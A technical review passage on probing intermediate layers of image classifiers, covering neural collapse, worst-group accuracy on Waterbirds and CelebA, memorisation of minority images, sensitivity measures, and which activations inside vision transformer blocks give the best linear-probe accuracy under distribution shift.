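Class count may also help explain why the ResNet-18 gained less from an earlier layer on CIFAR-100C than on CIFAR-10C, since the 100-class network probably compresses its features less. Both CIFAR networks were trained on 32-pixel images, so their results probably don't predict well how much an earlier layer would help in a network trained on ImageNet.

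### Training methods that limit collapse

If collapse causes the loss, one could try to prevent it during training instead of choosing an earlier layer afterwards. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, combined three changes. They added a penalty to the features of the main network, or encoder:

−(1/*N*) Σ<sub>n</sub> log min<sub>i≠n</sub> ‖**z**<sub>n</sub> − **z**<sub>i</sub>‖

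Here **z**<sub>n</sub> is the feature vector of image *n*, scaled to length 1, and *N* is the number of images in the batch. The penalty grows without limit as any image approaches its nearest neighbour, so a class can't shrink to a single point. They also replaced batch normalisation, which rescales features using statistics from the whole batch, with group normalisation, which uses each image alone. Between the encoder and the classifier, they added two layers with fixed weights that encourage collapse there.

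They trained the networks on ImageNet-100 and tested the encoder's features with probes on eight new datasets. They also measured OOD detection by the share of unfamiliar images the network wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. Each cell gives the ordinary network's error, then the modified network's.

| Network | New datasets | ImageNet-100 | OOD detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-17 | 49.5% / 41.9% | 12.2% / 12.6% | 94.9% / 65.1% |
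| ResNet-18 | 49.4% / 47.7% | 15.4% / 16.1% | 97.4% / 69.7% |
| ViT-Tiny | 52.7% / 52.6% | 31.8% / 32.0% | 90.2% / 83.2% |

The method raises error on the training task by less than one percentage point, but it greatly improves performance on new datasets only for the VGG. Much of that gain depends on the normalisation. With batch normalisation and the other two changes, the VGG's error on new datasets was 52.0%, higher than the ordinary network's. Vision transformers don't use batch normalisation, which may be why the method barely improved the ViT's transfer.

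The modified network still has a tunnel, in the two added layers. For the VGG, probes on those layers had an error of 66.4% on the new datasets, compared with 41.9% for probes on the encoder. On the training task, the encoder had an error of 15.5%, compared with 12.6% for the whole network. A user still has to use different layers for different tasks, but knows in advance which layers to use for each.

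Some collapse can help a network detect unfamiliar images. Across the layers of a VGG-17, Harun and colleagues found that more collapsed features were better for this but worse for classifying new datasets. Changing the temperature shows the same trade-off. Small starting scores made transfer worse, but Masarczyk and colleagues found that they also made a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 better at recognising CIFAR-100 images as unfamiliar. Its score rose from 77.8% to 87.5% on a measure where 50% is chance.

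Spreading features in every direction may not be ideal for transfer either. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) argues that a class needs to be compact only along the directions that separate it from other classes. Variation in the remaining directions does not harm the current task and may help with another. A penalty on the distance between neighbours does not distinguish between these two kinds of direction.

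Collapse can also return when someone adapts a network to a new task. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) combines features from several layers and trains them further. Without a penalty against collapse, validation accuracy began to fall after about 5,000 training steps.

Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito (2026), in *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training*, instead remove the late layers partway through training. After every epoch, they measure the ratio of within-class to between-class variance at each layer. They treat layers where this ratio has fallen since the first epoch as part of the tunnel. Once the set of tunnel layers has stayed the same for 15 epochs, they cut those layers off, attach a small classifier and continue training. The resulting network is much smaller and has similar accuracy on the training task. It may not transfer better,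 though, because the remaining layers could also collapse as training continues.

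## Accuracy by layer when the classifier sees only unshifted images

The tunnel studies trained their probes on labelled images from each new dataset. In the zero-shot setting of Uselis and Oh, the probe learns only from the network's own training images, and labelled shifted images serve only for validation. Some of the intermediate layers' largest leads over the last layer occur in this setting, up to 26 percentage points. These leads are harder to explain, because a probe can fail under shift even when its layer contains all the information needed to classify the images.

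### Results for rare groups

The table gives worst-group accuracy. The last column repeats the few-shot result for a last-layer classifier that learned from the whole balanced set.

| Dataset | Original network | Last layer, refitted on the original images | Best intermediate layer, same images | Last layer, balanced images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 79.4% | 87.1% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 56.0% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
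| MultiCelebA | below 20.8% | 20.8% | 46.0% | 76.4% |

The intermediate layers lead the refitted last layer by 7.7, 26.0 and 25.2 points. The margins of error on Waterbirds and CelebA are about one point, so chance cannot account for these leads. On both datasets, the best intermediate layer comes within seven points of a last-layer classifier fitted on balanced data. On MultiCelebA, the best intermediate layer more than doubles the last layer's accuracy but still misclassifies most images in its worst group.

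### Results for corrupted and restyled images

On CIFAR-10C, Uselis and Oh tested five convolutional networks (a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50, two DenseNets and a GoogLeNet), a vision transformer, and an MLP-Mixer, which processes image patches using only fully connected layers. Using the best intermediate layer instead of the last layer raised average accuracy by 2 to 5 points in every network. The transformer had the highest average accuracy, at 71%. On CIFAR-100C, the gain was about 3 points for a ResNet-18 and 1 point for a transformer.

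For the transformers, these gains are slightly larger than with plentiful shifted training images, where they were 1.3 points on CIFAR-10C and −0.2 on CIFAR-100C. So a transformer's last layer holds about as much usable information about corrupted images as its earlier layers do, but a classifier trained on clean images uses it somewhat less well.

The gains are smaller for changes of style. Uselis and Oh trained probes on ImageNet and averaged the results over several convolutional networks and transformers. The best intermediate layer beat the last layer by about 2 points on the cue-conflict and silhouette images, 0.91 points on ImageNet-A and 0.34 points on ImageNet-R. They suggest that the gains are larger on the cue-conflict and silhouette images because the 16 broad classes in those datasets depend more on cues such as shape. All four gains rely on oracle selection, which matters most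 for the two gains below one point.

### Comparison with other methods

Several methods improve worst-group accuracy without group labels for the training images. Uselis and Oh compare their classifiers with two of these methods, both of which train a second network. Just Train Twice (JTT) gives more weight to the training images that the first network misclassified. Correct-N-Contrast (CnC) uses the first network's predictions to find images that share a class but seem to differ in the spurious cue, and trains the second network to give them similar features.

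Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) list results for two more methods in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*. Their own method, memorisation-aware training (MAT), trains two networks on different halves of the data and uses each one's errors on the other half to decide which images to emphasise when training a third network. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) refits only the last layer and keeps the rest of the network frozen. All these methods, like the intermediate layer classifiers, use a labelled validation set to choose their settings.

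| Method | Parts trained after the original network | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refitted last layer | Linear classifier | 79.4% | 56.0% |
| Best intermediate layer | Linear classifier | 87.1% | 82.0% |
| AFR | Linear classifier on the last layer | 90.4% | 82.0% |
| JTT | A new network | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| CnC | A new network | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| MAT | New networks | 88.1% | 90.5% |

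The intermediate layer classifiers slightly outperform JTT with far less computation. CnC outperforms both, beating the intermediate layer by 6.8 points on CelebA, but it requires training a whole network. The figures come from different studies with different starting networks, so differences of a point or two mean little. Uselis and Oh label the refitted last layer "DFR", but they refit it without the balanced data that deep feature reweighting uses.

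AFR is the most informative comparison because it uses the last layer too. It refits the classifier on held-out images with the same group imbalance as the training set. Hill and colleagues give the weight of each image as proportional to

β e<sup>−γp</sup>

where *p* is the probability that the original network gave to the correct class, γ is a setting, and β is one divided by the number of held-out images in that class. With γ = 4, an image with *p* = 0.1 counts about 30 times as much as one from the same class with *p* = 0.95. Since the network tends to misclassify the rare groups, this partly balances the data without group labels.

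AFR equals the best intermediate layer on CelebA and beats it by 3.3 points on Waterbirds. So the last layer's features can support a good classifier even when all the training images are unshifted, if the loss gives enough weight to the exceptions. Ordinary refitting, which weights every image equally, does much worse. One could also apply AFR's weights at an intermediate layer, but Uselis and Oh did not test this.

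### The layer profiles on Waterbirds and CelebA

On Waterbirds, the zero-shot probe reached 86.7% accuracy at layer 7 and 79.4% at layer 8. With balanced training data, the two layers had practically equal accuracy, so the seven-point gap arises only when the probe learns from the original images.

On CelebA, the zero-shot probe reached 80.6% at layer 5, the output of the second stage, and 56.0% at layer 8. The overall CelebA result of 82.0% is slightly higher than the layer 5 figure, and the Waterbirds result of 87.1% is slightly higher than the layer 7 figure. Choosing a layer separately for each of a dataset's five networks would produce such differences.

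Accuracy on unshifted images generally rises with depth, so choosing a layer by its accuracy on ordinary validation images would tend to favor a late one. On CelebA, that choice could lower worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points.

### Why information alone cannot explain the gains

The shape-and-colour example shows how a probe can fail even when its input features contain the answer. Suppose that in training, colour agrees with the label 90% of the time and shape 75% of the time, and that the two are independent given the label. As before, the middle layer holds both values, and only shape still predicts the label after the shift.

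With colour *c* and shape *s* each equal to +1 or −1, the best classifier for the training distribution computes the log-odds of the label as

*c* ln 9 + *s* ln 3 ≈ 2.20*c* + 1.10*s*

Colour has twice the weight of shape, so the predicted class always follows colour. Shape affects only the confidence, which is 96% when the two cues agree and 75% when they conflict. The classifier is right 90% of the time on unshifted images and 50% of the time after the shift. A probe trained on shifted images would reach 75% on the same features.

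Besides retaining shape, an earlier layer must therefore lead a probe trained on the original images to rely more on shape than on colour. This could happen, for example, if colour is harder to read from that layer. If a linear probe on the layer misreads colour a quarter of the time, its reading agrees with the training label only 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of the time. Shape is then the better cue, so the best linear classifier follows it.

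| Colour at this layer | Accuracy on unshifted images | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Always readable | 90% | 50% |
| Misread 25% of the time | 75% | 75% |

The switch happens once the probe misreads colour more than 18.75% of the time. The second layer in the table contains no more information about shape than the first. Like the intermediate layers of real networks, it gives lower accuracy on unshifted images but higher accuracy after the shift.

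This could help explain why CelebA gains so much from such an early layer. Hair colour is a simple visual property, while recognising gender from a face probably takes more processing. At layer 5, hair colour may already be easy to predict from the features when gender is not. Probes trained to predict gender at each layer would test this, but Uselis and Oh do not report any.

On Waterbirds, the averaging step between layers 7 and 8 may matter more. Suppose the bird covers 10 of the 49 positions and the background covers the other 39, and each activates its own channel equally strongly wherever it appears. After averaging, the background's channel is 3.9 times as strong as the bird's. The probe then needs a weight 3.9 times as large to get the same effect from the bird, so an L1 penalty favors the background. At layer 7, the probe can use a single position for each cue, so both need the same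 weight and incur the same penalty.

The bird's position varies between photographs, which would reduce this advantage. Still, the calculation shows how averaging could make a probe rely more on the background without removing the information about the bird. It is also consistent with layers 7 and 8 performing almost equally on CIFAR-10C, where the grid has only four positions and averaging changes less.

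### The sensitivity explanation

Uselis and Oh propose a different reason, which is that intermediate features change less when the images change. A boundary fitted to the training features would then still lie in the right place for shifted images. To test this, they compare the training and test images of each group *g*, such as blond men. For two sets of images *D*<sub>1</sub> and *D*<sub>2</sub>, they first compute the average squared distance between their features at layer *l*:

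dist<sub>l</sub>(*D*<sub>1</sub>, *D*<sub>2</sub>) = (1 / |*D*<sub>1</sub>||*D*<sub>2</sub>|) Σ<sub>i,j</sub> ‖**r**<sub>l</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>) − **r**<sub>l</sub>(*x*′<sub>j</sub>)‖²

Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is an image from the first set and *x*′<sub>j</sub> one from the second. The sensitivity score is

sens<sub>l</sub> = |1 − dist<sub>l</sub>(train<sub>g</sub>, test<sub>g</sub>) / dist<sub>l</sub>(train<sub>g</sub>, train<sub>g</sub>)|

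A score of 0 means that the test images are, on average, as far from the training images as the training images are from one another.

Take two invented layers with a single feature each, and a group with two training images and two test images.

| Layer | Training features | Test features | Average squared distance within training | Average squared distance, training to test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
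| Middle | 0 and 4 | 1 and 5 | 8 | 9 | 0.125 |
| Last | 2 and 3 | 1 and 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 8 |

At the middle layer, the squared distances from training to test images are 1, 25, 9 and 1, which average 9. Within the training set they are 0, 16, 16 and 0, which average 8. The score is therefore |1 − 9/8| = 0.125. The same calculation for the last layer gives |1 − 4.5/0.5| = 8.

In the real networks, minority groups generally had higher scores than majority groups, especially at deeper layers. On CelebA and MultiCelebA, minority groups had clearly higher scores at the last layer than at the intermediate layers, where the scores of all the groups were often about equally low. In two-dimensional projections of the features, the training and test images of a minority group were also furthest apart at the last layer. Uselis and Oh found similar results for the corrupted CIFAR images.

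### What the sensitivity score measures

The invented layers have identical test features, 1 and 5. The last layer's score is 64 times as high only because its training features are closer together. To see why, write *V* for a set's average squared distance from its own mean **μ**. The score then simplifies to

sens<sub>l</sub> = |*V*<sub>test</sub> − *V*<sub>train</sub> + ‖**μ**<sub>test</sub> − **μ**<sub>train</sub>‖²| / (2*V*<sub>train</sub>)

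Because *V*<sub>train</sub> is in the denominator, a layer that compresses its training images tends to score high. In the example, the training and test feature means are actually closer at the last layer, 0.5 apart instead of 1. The terms in the numerator can also cancel, so a layer can score 0 even if its test features have moved, as long as they have also become less spread out.

Averaging over positions complicates the comparison of layers 7 and 8 in the same way. It removes variation in where things appear in the image, which can shrink *V*<sub>train</sub> and raise the score even if that variation never affected the probe.

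Rare groups pose a more basic problem. In CelebA, the test images of blond men are the same kind as the training images of blond men, and the shift changes only how much the group counts. A network that had seen neither set would score close to 0 for this group at every layer, apart from sampling error. A high score at the last layer means that the network gives its training images different features from new images of the same kind, which is a sign of memorisation rather than sensitivity to a shift.

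Uselis and Oh suggest that memorisation of minority images is a likely reason for the last layer's poor zero-shot results, so their two explanations for rare groups may be the same.

### Total variation distance

Uselis and Oh also measured sensitivity one feature at a time. They sorted each feature's values into 40 bins and compared the resulting histograms, *P* for unshifted images and *Q* for shifted ones, using the total variation distance (TVD):

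TVD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ<sub>x</sub> |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|

If a feature's histogram has two bins, and the first contains half of the clean images and 80% of the corrupted images, the total variation distance (TVD) is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. Identical histograms give 0, and histograms with no overlap give 1. A layer's TVD is the average over all its features.

Under-represented groups generally had higher TVDs at the last layer than at intermediate layers, and the groups also differed more from each other at the last layer. These comparisons are between training images and new images of the same group, so memorisation affects them too.

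Small samples also affect them. To treat the groups equally, Uselis and Oh limited each group to 67 images on Waterbirds, 1,387 on CelebA and 40 on MultiCelebA. With 40 images in each of two sets and 40 equally likely bins, the expected TVD is about 0.5 even if both sets come from the same distribution. It is about 0.4 with 67 images and 0.1 with 1,387. The estimate of 0.1 for CelebA is probably too low for blond men, since Hill and colleagues count only 182 of them in the validation set.

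This chance level is lower for a feature that is zero for most images, because its values fill few bins. Averages over many positions are less often exactly zero, so the last layer's TVD could be higher even without any shift. Comparing groups at the same layer is safer, because their chance levels should be similar.

The corrupted CIFAR images give better evidence. Uselis and Oh compared clean and corrupted versions of validation images, with 10,000 in each set. The network had trained on neither set, so memorisation cannot produce a difference, and the chance-level TVD is only about 0.04. The TVDs were similar across layers but generally lower at the intermediate ones. Layers with higher TVDs tended to have lower accuracy. The plot of this relationship omits layer 7 on CIFAR-10C because it was nearly identical to layer 8.

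This is still a correlation across a handful of layers in one kind of network. Depth, compression and the number of features also change from layer to layer, and any of them could affect accuracy. Low sensitivity alone doesn't make a layer useful. A layer that gave every image the same features would have a TVD of 0, but its classifier couldn't tell the classes apart. Both measures also count movement in every direction equally, though a classifier makes new errors only when images cross its decision boundary.

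A stronger test would vary one layer's sensitivity while keeping its depth fixed, for example by training otherwise identical networks on images with different amounts of added noise. If sensitivity matters, the layer's zero-shot accuracy should rise as its TVD falls.

### Memorisation of rare training images

A network that memorises exceptions can fit its training set without learning the rule that would cover them. Bayat and colleagues demonstrate this with a classifier whose inputs combine a core feature that always indicates the label, a stronger spurious feature that agrees with the label 90% of the time, and random noise specific to each example. Without the noise, the classifier first learns the spurious feature and then shifts to the core feature to fit the remaining 10%. When the noise is present, the classifier can use it to memorise each exception. Once the training loss reaches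 zero, further training gives the classifier no reason to learn the core feature, so it fails on new exceptions.

They also prove this for linear models under certain conditions. One is that the spurious feature must be much stronger than

σ √(*d*/*m*)

where σ is the size of the noise, *d* the number of noise dimensions and *m* the number of training examples that follow the spurious rule. For a rough comparison, we can treat every feature in a ResNet-50 as a noise dimension. Waterbirds has 4,555 training images with matching backgrounds, so √(*d*/*m*) is 0.7 for the 2,048 features at layer 8 and 4.7 for the 100,352 features at layer 7. The condition is therefore harder to meet at layer 7. When it fails, the theorem makes no prediction, so it cannot explain layer 7's better results. But neither does it imply that a probe with more features must depend more on the background.

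Memorisation could harm a zero-shot probe at the last layer. Suppose the network has memorised a photograph of a waterbird on land, so that the photograph's last-layer features resemble those of other waterbirds. A probe trained on these features can classify the photograph correctly without learning anything from it about how to handle new birds on unusual backgrounds. At an earlier layer, the network may have changed the photograph's features less. They would then still differ from those of typical waterbirds, and the probe would have to use the bird to classify the photograph correctly.

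In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) looked for memorisation in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. The table shows the network's accuracy on its training images and on new ones.

| Group | Training images | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 97.6% | 96.3% |
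| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 69.6% | 57.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 47.8% | 35.7% |

Training accuracy is about 12 points higher than test accuracy in each minority group and at most 1.4 points higher in the majority groups, which suggests that the network memorised some of the minority images. But it misclassified more than half of the landbirds on water even in its training set, so memorisation explains only a small part of that group's 64% test error. Networks trained for longer or with other settings may memorise more.

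You and colleagues then zeroed up to three channels, choosing those with the largest weights or gradients. This changed training accuracy by as much as 12 points in the minority groups but by no more than 2.2 points in the majority groups. Test accuracy on the same groups stayed relatively stable, which suggests that these channels matter mainly for particular training images. If minority images were simply closer to the classifier's boundary, where any disturbance flips more of them, test accuracy would probably have changed too.

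When You and colleagues repeated the test one layer at a time, they found these channels in many early layers as well as at the end of the network. This agrees with later work summarised in *FairDropout* (2025), a paper on limiting memorisation to chosen neurons. That work found that memorisation can arise at any depth, whereas early studies had placed it mainly in late layers. However, an early channel can contribute to memorisation that becomes visible only after later layers have processed its output. The findings therefore weaken the idea that only the last layers memorise, but do not show that probes on early layers are equally affected.

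You et al. also fine-tuned networks to give similar features with and without the selected channels. Worst-group accuracy rose by 16.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.8 on CelebA for a ResNet-50, and by 23.8 and 9.5 points for a small vision transformer. But they acknowledge that the procedure also gives difficult images more weight in the loss. AFR achieves large gains through reweighting alone, so these improvements are weak evidence that memorisation was the cause.

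Two results from Hill and colleagues count against memorisation as the main cause. They measured neural collapse in ResNet-50s during training on Waterbirds and CelebA, expecting training images to collapse and new images not to. Collapse did not occur within the usual training time, and the values for training and held-out images stayed within a factor of ten of each other. The same was true of a small Swin transformer, which computes attention within local windows. However, these measurements cover whole classes. The 56 waterbirds on land are only 5% of the waterbirds, so the network could memorise all of them with little effect on the average. The feature count of 100,352 also implies that the measurements were taken before the averaging step, at what Uselis and Oh call layer 7.

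The second result comes closer to directly testing whether memorised features mislead the last-layer classifier. If they do, refitting the classifier on images the network has never seen should help, even when those images have the same group imbalance. Hill and colleagues found no clear gain, as worst-group accuracy fell or stayed within one standard deviation of the ordinary network's. But their held-out set for Waterbirds was a fifth of the training data, which would contain only about 11 waterbirds on land. A classifier might not learn much from so few exceptions, whether or not the network had memorised them. Running the same comparison at several layers of one network, with larger minority groups, would distinguish the two explanations.

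### The gain from refitting the last layer

Refitting the last layer on the network's own training images raised worst-group accuracy by 4.5 points on Waterbirds and 9.1 on CelebA. Uselis and Oh call this result intriguing but do not explain it. The original and refitted classifiers use the same features, the same images and the same kind of loss, so one would expect them to have similar accuracy.

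The group balance of the refitting data explains most of the gains that Hill and colleagues examined. For instance, an earlier method appeared to improve Waterbirds results without balancing the groups, but it had refitted the classifier on half of the validation set, where each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water. Group balance can't be the reason here, because the zero-shot classifier learns from the original unbalanced training images.

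*Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) replaced the balanced refitting sets of several last-layer methods with unbalanced sets of the same size, using gradients to decide how many images each group should contribute. Worst-group accuracy stayed about the same or improved, so exact balance is unnecessary. But the experiment still changed the mix of groups and doesn't settle whether refitting helps when the mix is unchanged. Kirichenko and colleagues reported in 2022 that refitting on training images works less well than refitting on held-out ones, which makes any gain from the training images more surprising.

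The most likely cause is how Uselis and Oh fitted the classifier. They chose the learning rate and L1 penalty that worked best on labelled shifted images. Hill and colleagues, who found no gain from unbalanced data, used a fixed learning rate and no penalty. The penalty leaves the classifier fewer features for fitting individual exceptions. In the few-shot setting, Uselis and Oh also noticed that stronger penalties helped last-layer retraining. Refitting the classifier with fixed settings and no penalty would show how much of the gain comes from these choices.

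The best intermediate layer beats the last layer by 7.7 points on Waterbirds, but Holstege and colleagues gained up to 13.5 points there from whitening, so a better-fitted last-layer probe might close the gap. The 26-point lead on CelebA would be harder to close this way, although AFR closes it by reweighting the training images.

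## Which layers and which parts of a vision transformer to probe

In Uselis and Oh's few-shot tests, probing earlier layers helped vision transformers much less than it helped ResNets. Other researchers disagree about whether it helps transformers at all, partly because they tested different images and tasks. The gain also depends on which of a transformer block's internal activations the probe takes as input.

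### Conflicting results on late layers

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) mainly covers language models. On 32 text tasks, the best intermediate layer beat the last one by 2% to 16% on average, and often lay near the middle of the network. The paper also reports probes of five vision transformers on ImageNet-1K. In four of them, accuracy rose all the way to the last layer. These four were BEiT and MAE, which learn to fill in hidden patches; DINOv2, which learns from altered copies of unlabelled images; and a ViT trained on labels.

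The exception was AIM, whose accuracy peaked in the middle layers. AIM is autoregressive: it learns by predicting each patch from the ones before it, as a language model predicts the next word. Skean and colleagues concluded that autoregressive training produces the peak because it leads the network to compress its input in the middle layers and expand it again later. One autoregressive vision model is weak evidence for this, since any other unusual feature of AIM could produce the same pattern.

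Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, found strong intermediate layers in a model that is not autoregressive. They used contrastive learning to train a transformer with 1.9 billion parameters to match images and videos with their captions, then froze it and compared its layers on classification, questions about images, object detection, depth estimation and tracking. Some intermediate layers came close to the best specialised models on language and spatial tasks, but performance usually fell quickly towards the end of the network.

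The fall was smaller when the task was closer to the model's original training. Matching images with captions is close to classification but not the same, so these results are only indirect evidence about classifiers. They still weaken the case that autoregression is the only cause. In the same tests, DINOv2's ability to read text in images peaked in the middle layers and then dropped, although Skean and colleagues found that its ImageNet accuracy rose up to the last layer.

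Bolya and colleagues also followed a smaller model through a series of changes to its training. Together, the changes raised the best layer's detection score by almost 10 points, but the last layer's score stopped improving after an early change. The researchers suggest that the last six layers mainly assemble the single vector that training compares with the caption, which would make those layers act like a projection head.

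### Testing on images the network already knows

In March 2026, Odonnat and colleagues proposed a simpler reason for the rising profiles. The models with those profiles had seen ImageNet during pretraining, so testing them on ImageNet involved no distribution shift, and late layers specialised for the pretraining data would do well.

To test this, they probed every block of their ImageNet-pretrained ViT-Base (86 million parameters) on 11 datasets. They also fine-tuned the network on each dataset, training all its weights further, and then probed it again.

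In a repeat of the experiment in November, Odonnat and colleagues used accuracy after fine-tuning as a rough measure of how far each dataset lies from the pretraining data. They report 99.2% for Flowers102, 99.0% for CIFAR-10, 97.2% for CIFAR-10 with altered contrast and 89.6% for CIFAR-10 with speckle noise. In the frozen network, the last layer did well on Flowers102 but fell further behind the intermediate layers on datasets with lower fine-tuned accuracy. After fine-tuning, probe accuracy rose with depth on all four datasets, as it had when Alain and Bengio probed networks on the task the networks were trained for.

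This supports the idea that late layers suit the data they were trained on, but the measure of distance is crude. Strong speckle noise hides much of a 32-pixel photograph, so a network would make more errors on such images even if it had trained only on them. Fine-tuning also trains the network on new images and new labels at the same time. Fine-tuning it on noisy images with their original ImageNet labels would help to separate the two effects.

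Familiarity with ImageNet doesn't explain why AIM peaked at a middle layer on the same dataset, so autoregressive training may still matter. Odonnat and colleagues conclude only that autoregressive training is not the whole explanation.

### Eight probing points in one block

Nearly all these comparisons use probes only on the output of a transformer block. A block also computes several intermediate vectors, and a probe can read any of them. In the table, **x** is an input vector to a ViT-Base block, either the class token or a patch token.

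| Probing point | What the block computes | Numbers per vector |
|---|---|---|
| LN1 | **x** after normalisation | 768 |
| MHA | The attention step, applied to LN1 | 768 |
| RC1 | **x** + MHA | 768 |
| LN2 | RC1 after normalisation | 768 |
| FC1 | **W**<sub>1</sub> LN2 + **b**<sub>1</sub> | 3,072 |
| Act | GELU(FC1) | 3,072 |
| FC2 | **W**<sub>2</sub> Act + **b**<sub>2</sub> | 768 |
| RC2 | RC1 + FC2 | 768 |

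GELU is an activation function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. The feedforward network consists of FC1, Act (the feedforward activation) and FC2. RC2 is the block's output on the residual stream.

Some of these points are linear functions of others, which limits what a linear probe can gain from them. A probe with weights **V** and offsets **c** on FC1 computes

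**V**(**W**<sub>1</sub> LN2 + **b**<sub>1</sub>) + **c** = (**VW**<sub>1</sub>) LN2 + (**Vb**<sub>1</sub> + **c**)

FC1 is a linear layer applied to LN2, so every linear probe on FC1 is equivalent to a linear probe on LN2. FC1 has four times as many dimensions, but a linear probe on it can't separate any classes that a linear probe on LN2 can't. Likewise, every linear probe on FC2 has an exact equivalent on Act. Act is a non-linear function of FC1, so a linear probe on Act can draw boundaries that no linear probe on LN2 can.

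Odonnat and colleagues probed all eight points in every block of ViT-Base in their March study. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer for four of the points.

| Dataset | LN2 | Act | FC2 | RC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 96.62% | 91.64% | 95.23% | 96.62% |
| Pets | 89.51% | 83.46% | 85.80% | 89.18% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.20% | 85.30% | 89.98% | 92.07% |
| CIFAR-10, motion blur | 67.75% | 71.15% | 60.90% | 67.75% |
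| CIFAR-10, speckle noise | 59.95% | 63.35% | 58.00% | 59.80% |
| Sketches | 33.07% | 34.90% | 28.45% | 32.99% |

Act was the best of the eight locations probed on 7 of the 11 datasets, including all five kinds of corruption. It beat the block output by 3.6 points on speckle noise but was 6.8 points worse on CIFAR-10.

Missing information can't fully explain Act's low scores on the easier datasets. On CIFAR-10, the probe on Act did worse than the one on FC2, even though any linear classifier on FC2 can be reproduced on Act. The fitting procedure must have produced a worse classifier, perhaps because it overfitted Act's larger number of features or stopped too early. With better fitting, Act might have done well on these datasets too.

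Odonnat and colleagues suggest that the feedforward network separates properties of the image by spreading them over more dimensions, and that GELU then filters out noise. They also point out that the residual stream carries information from all earlier blocks, which could explain why accuracy at RC2 and LN2 changes less with depth.

### Choosing the layer and the point together

In November 2026, Odonnat and colleagues extended the comparison to 15 models with between 22 million and 7 billion parameters. They tested three ViTs trained on labels and four models each from DINOv2, its successor DINOv3, and AIMv2, a newer relative of AIM. The 18 datasets include ordinary photographs, satellite images, drawings, corrupted CIFAR-10 images, wildlife photographs and microscope images of cells. They evaluated eight points in each of the models' 340 blocks on these datasets and another 15 corrupted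 test sets, for a total of 89,760 evaluations.

They measured every gain against the output of the last block. If acc(*l*, *m*) is the accuracy at depth *l* and probing point *m*, and 100 stands for the last block, the gain is

*g*(*l*, *m*) = acc(*l*, *m*) − acc(100, RC2)

They then took the largest gain from three kinds of search:

- *G*<sub>layer</sub> = max<sub>l</sub> *g*(*l*, RC2), which changes only the layer
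- *G*<sub>module</sub> = max<sub>m</sub> *g*(100, *m*), which changes only the point within the last block
- *G*<sub>joint</sub> = max<sub>l,m</sub> *g*(*l*, *m*), which changes both

For an invented example, take a network with two layers and two probing points.

| Layer | RC2 | Act |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | 72% | 76% |
| Last | 70% | 73% |

Probing the best layer of the residual stream gains 2 points, which is 33% of the 6 points gained by probing the best combination of layer and part. Probing Act, the best part of the last layer, gains 3 points, or 50%.

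In the real models, the best combination of layer and point within the block gained up to 10 percentage points. Changing only the point generally gained more than changing only the layer, even though the last block has just 8 points to choose from and the networks have 12 to 40 layers. All three gains are oracle selections, meaning that the best option was picked using the test results. Chance inflates the gain from changing both the most, because that gain is the best of 96 to 320 combinations and some test sets have only 2,000 images.

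Act was in the best pair of layer and part for 64.8% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset. LN2 came next at 9.3%, while the block output was at 5.9% and FC1 at 0.4%. With no search, Act in the last block recovered 41.9% of the possible gain on average. The best layer of Act recovered 78.1%, compared with 31.9% for the best layer of the residual stream.

Odonnat and colleagues checked whether Act gives higher accuracy simply because it has more features, using the equally wide FC1 as a control. In the last block of the 307-million-parameter ViT, average accuracy was 64.3% at FC1, 66.0% at RC2 and 68.2% at Act. The control is weaker than it seems because FC1 is a linear function of LN2, so it can vary in no more independent directions than LN2, while Act can vary in more. A better control would pass LN2 through a random matrix and GELU to produce as many features as Act has.

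Averaging may also favour Act in the November study, where the probes average over all patches. Suppose one FC1 value is 3 on half the patches of an image and −3 on the other half, and is 0 everywhere in another image. Both images average 0 at FC1. GELU leaves 3 almost unchanged and turns −3 into nearly 0, so after the activation the averages are about 1.5 and 0. The averaged activation can therefore reveal something present in part of an image even when the FC1 values cancel out.

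### The activation in the last layers

The two studies seem to conflict on which layer's activation to probe. In March, Odonnat and colleagues found that the accuracy of probes on the activation fell sharply in the last layers when the shift was strong. They recommended probing it only in intermediate layers and called LN2 the safer choice. In November, they proposed the last layer's activation as a fixed probing point for vision models.

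The March probes use the class token, while the November probes average only the patch vectors. This difference matters most at the end of a ViT trained on labels. Such a network classifies from the class token alone, so training shapes that token for the pretraining classes but does not directly optimize the patch vectors leaving the last block.

The choice of vectors also affects the best accuracy a probe can reach. For ViT-Base on speckle noise, the best pair reached 63.4% with the class token in the March study and 70.6% with averaged patches in the November study. On sketches the figures were 34.9% and 42.4%, but on clean CIFAR-10 both were about 92%. The studies also differed in image preparation and feature scaling, so averaging may not explain the whole difference.

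But averaging can't resolve the disagreement. The November study by Odonnat and colleagues also included a ViT-Base, and probing its last activation lowered accuracy on all 18 datasets, even with averaged patches. The table shows average accuracy over the datasets for some of their models.

| Model | RC2, last block | Act, last block | Best pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 61.8% | 55.2% | 65.2% |
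| ViT-Large | 66.0% | 68.2% | 70.3% |
| ViT-Huge | 60.4% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| DINOv2, 1.1 billion parameters | 79.5% | 80.6% | 81.8% |
| DINOv3, 22 million | 71.0% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
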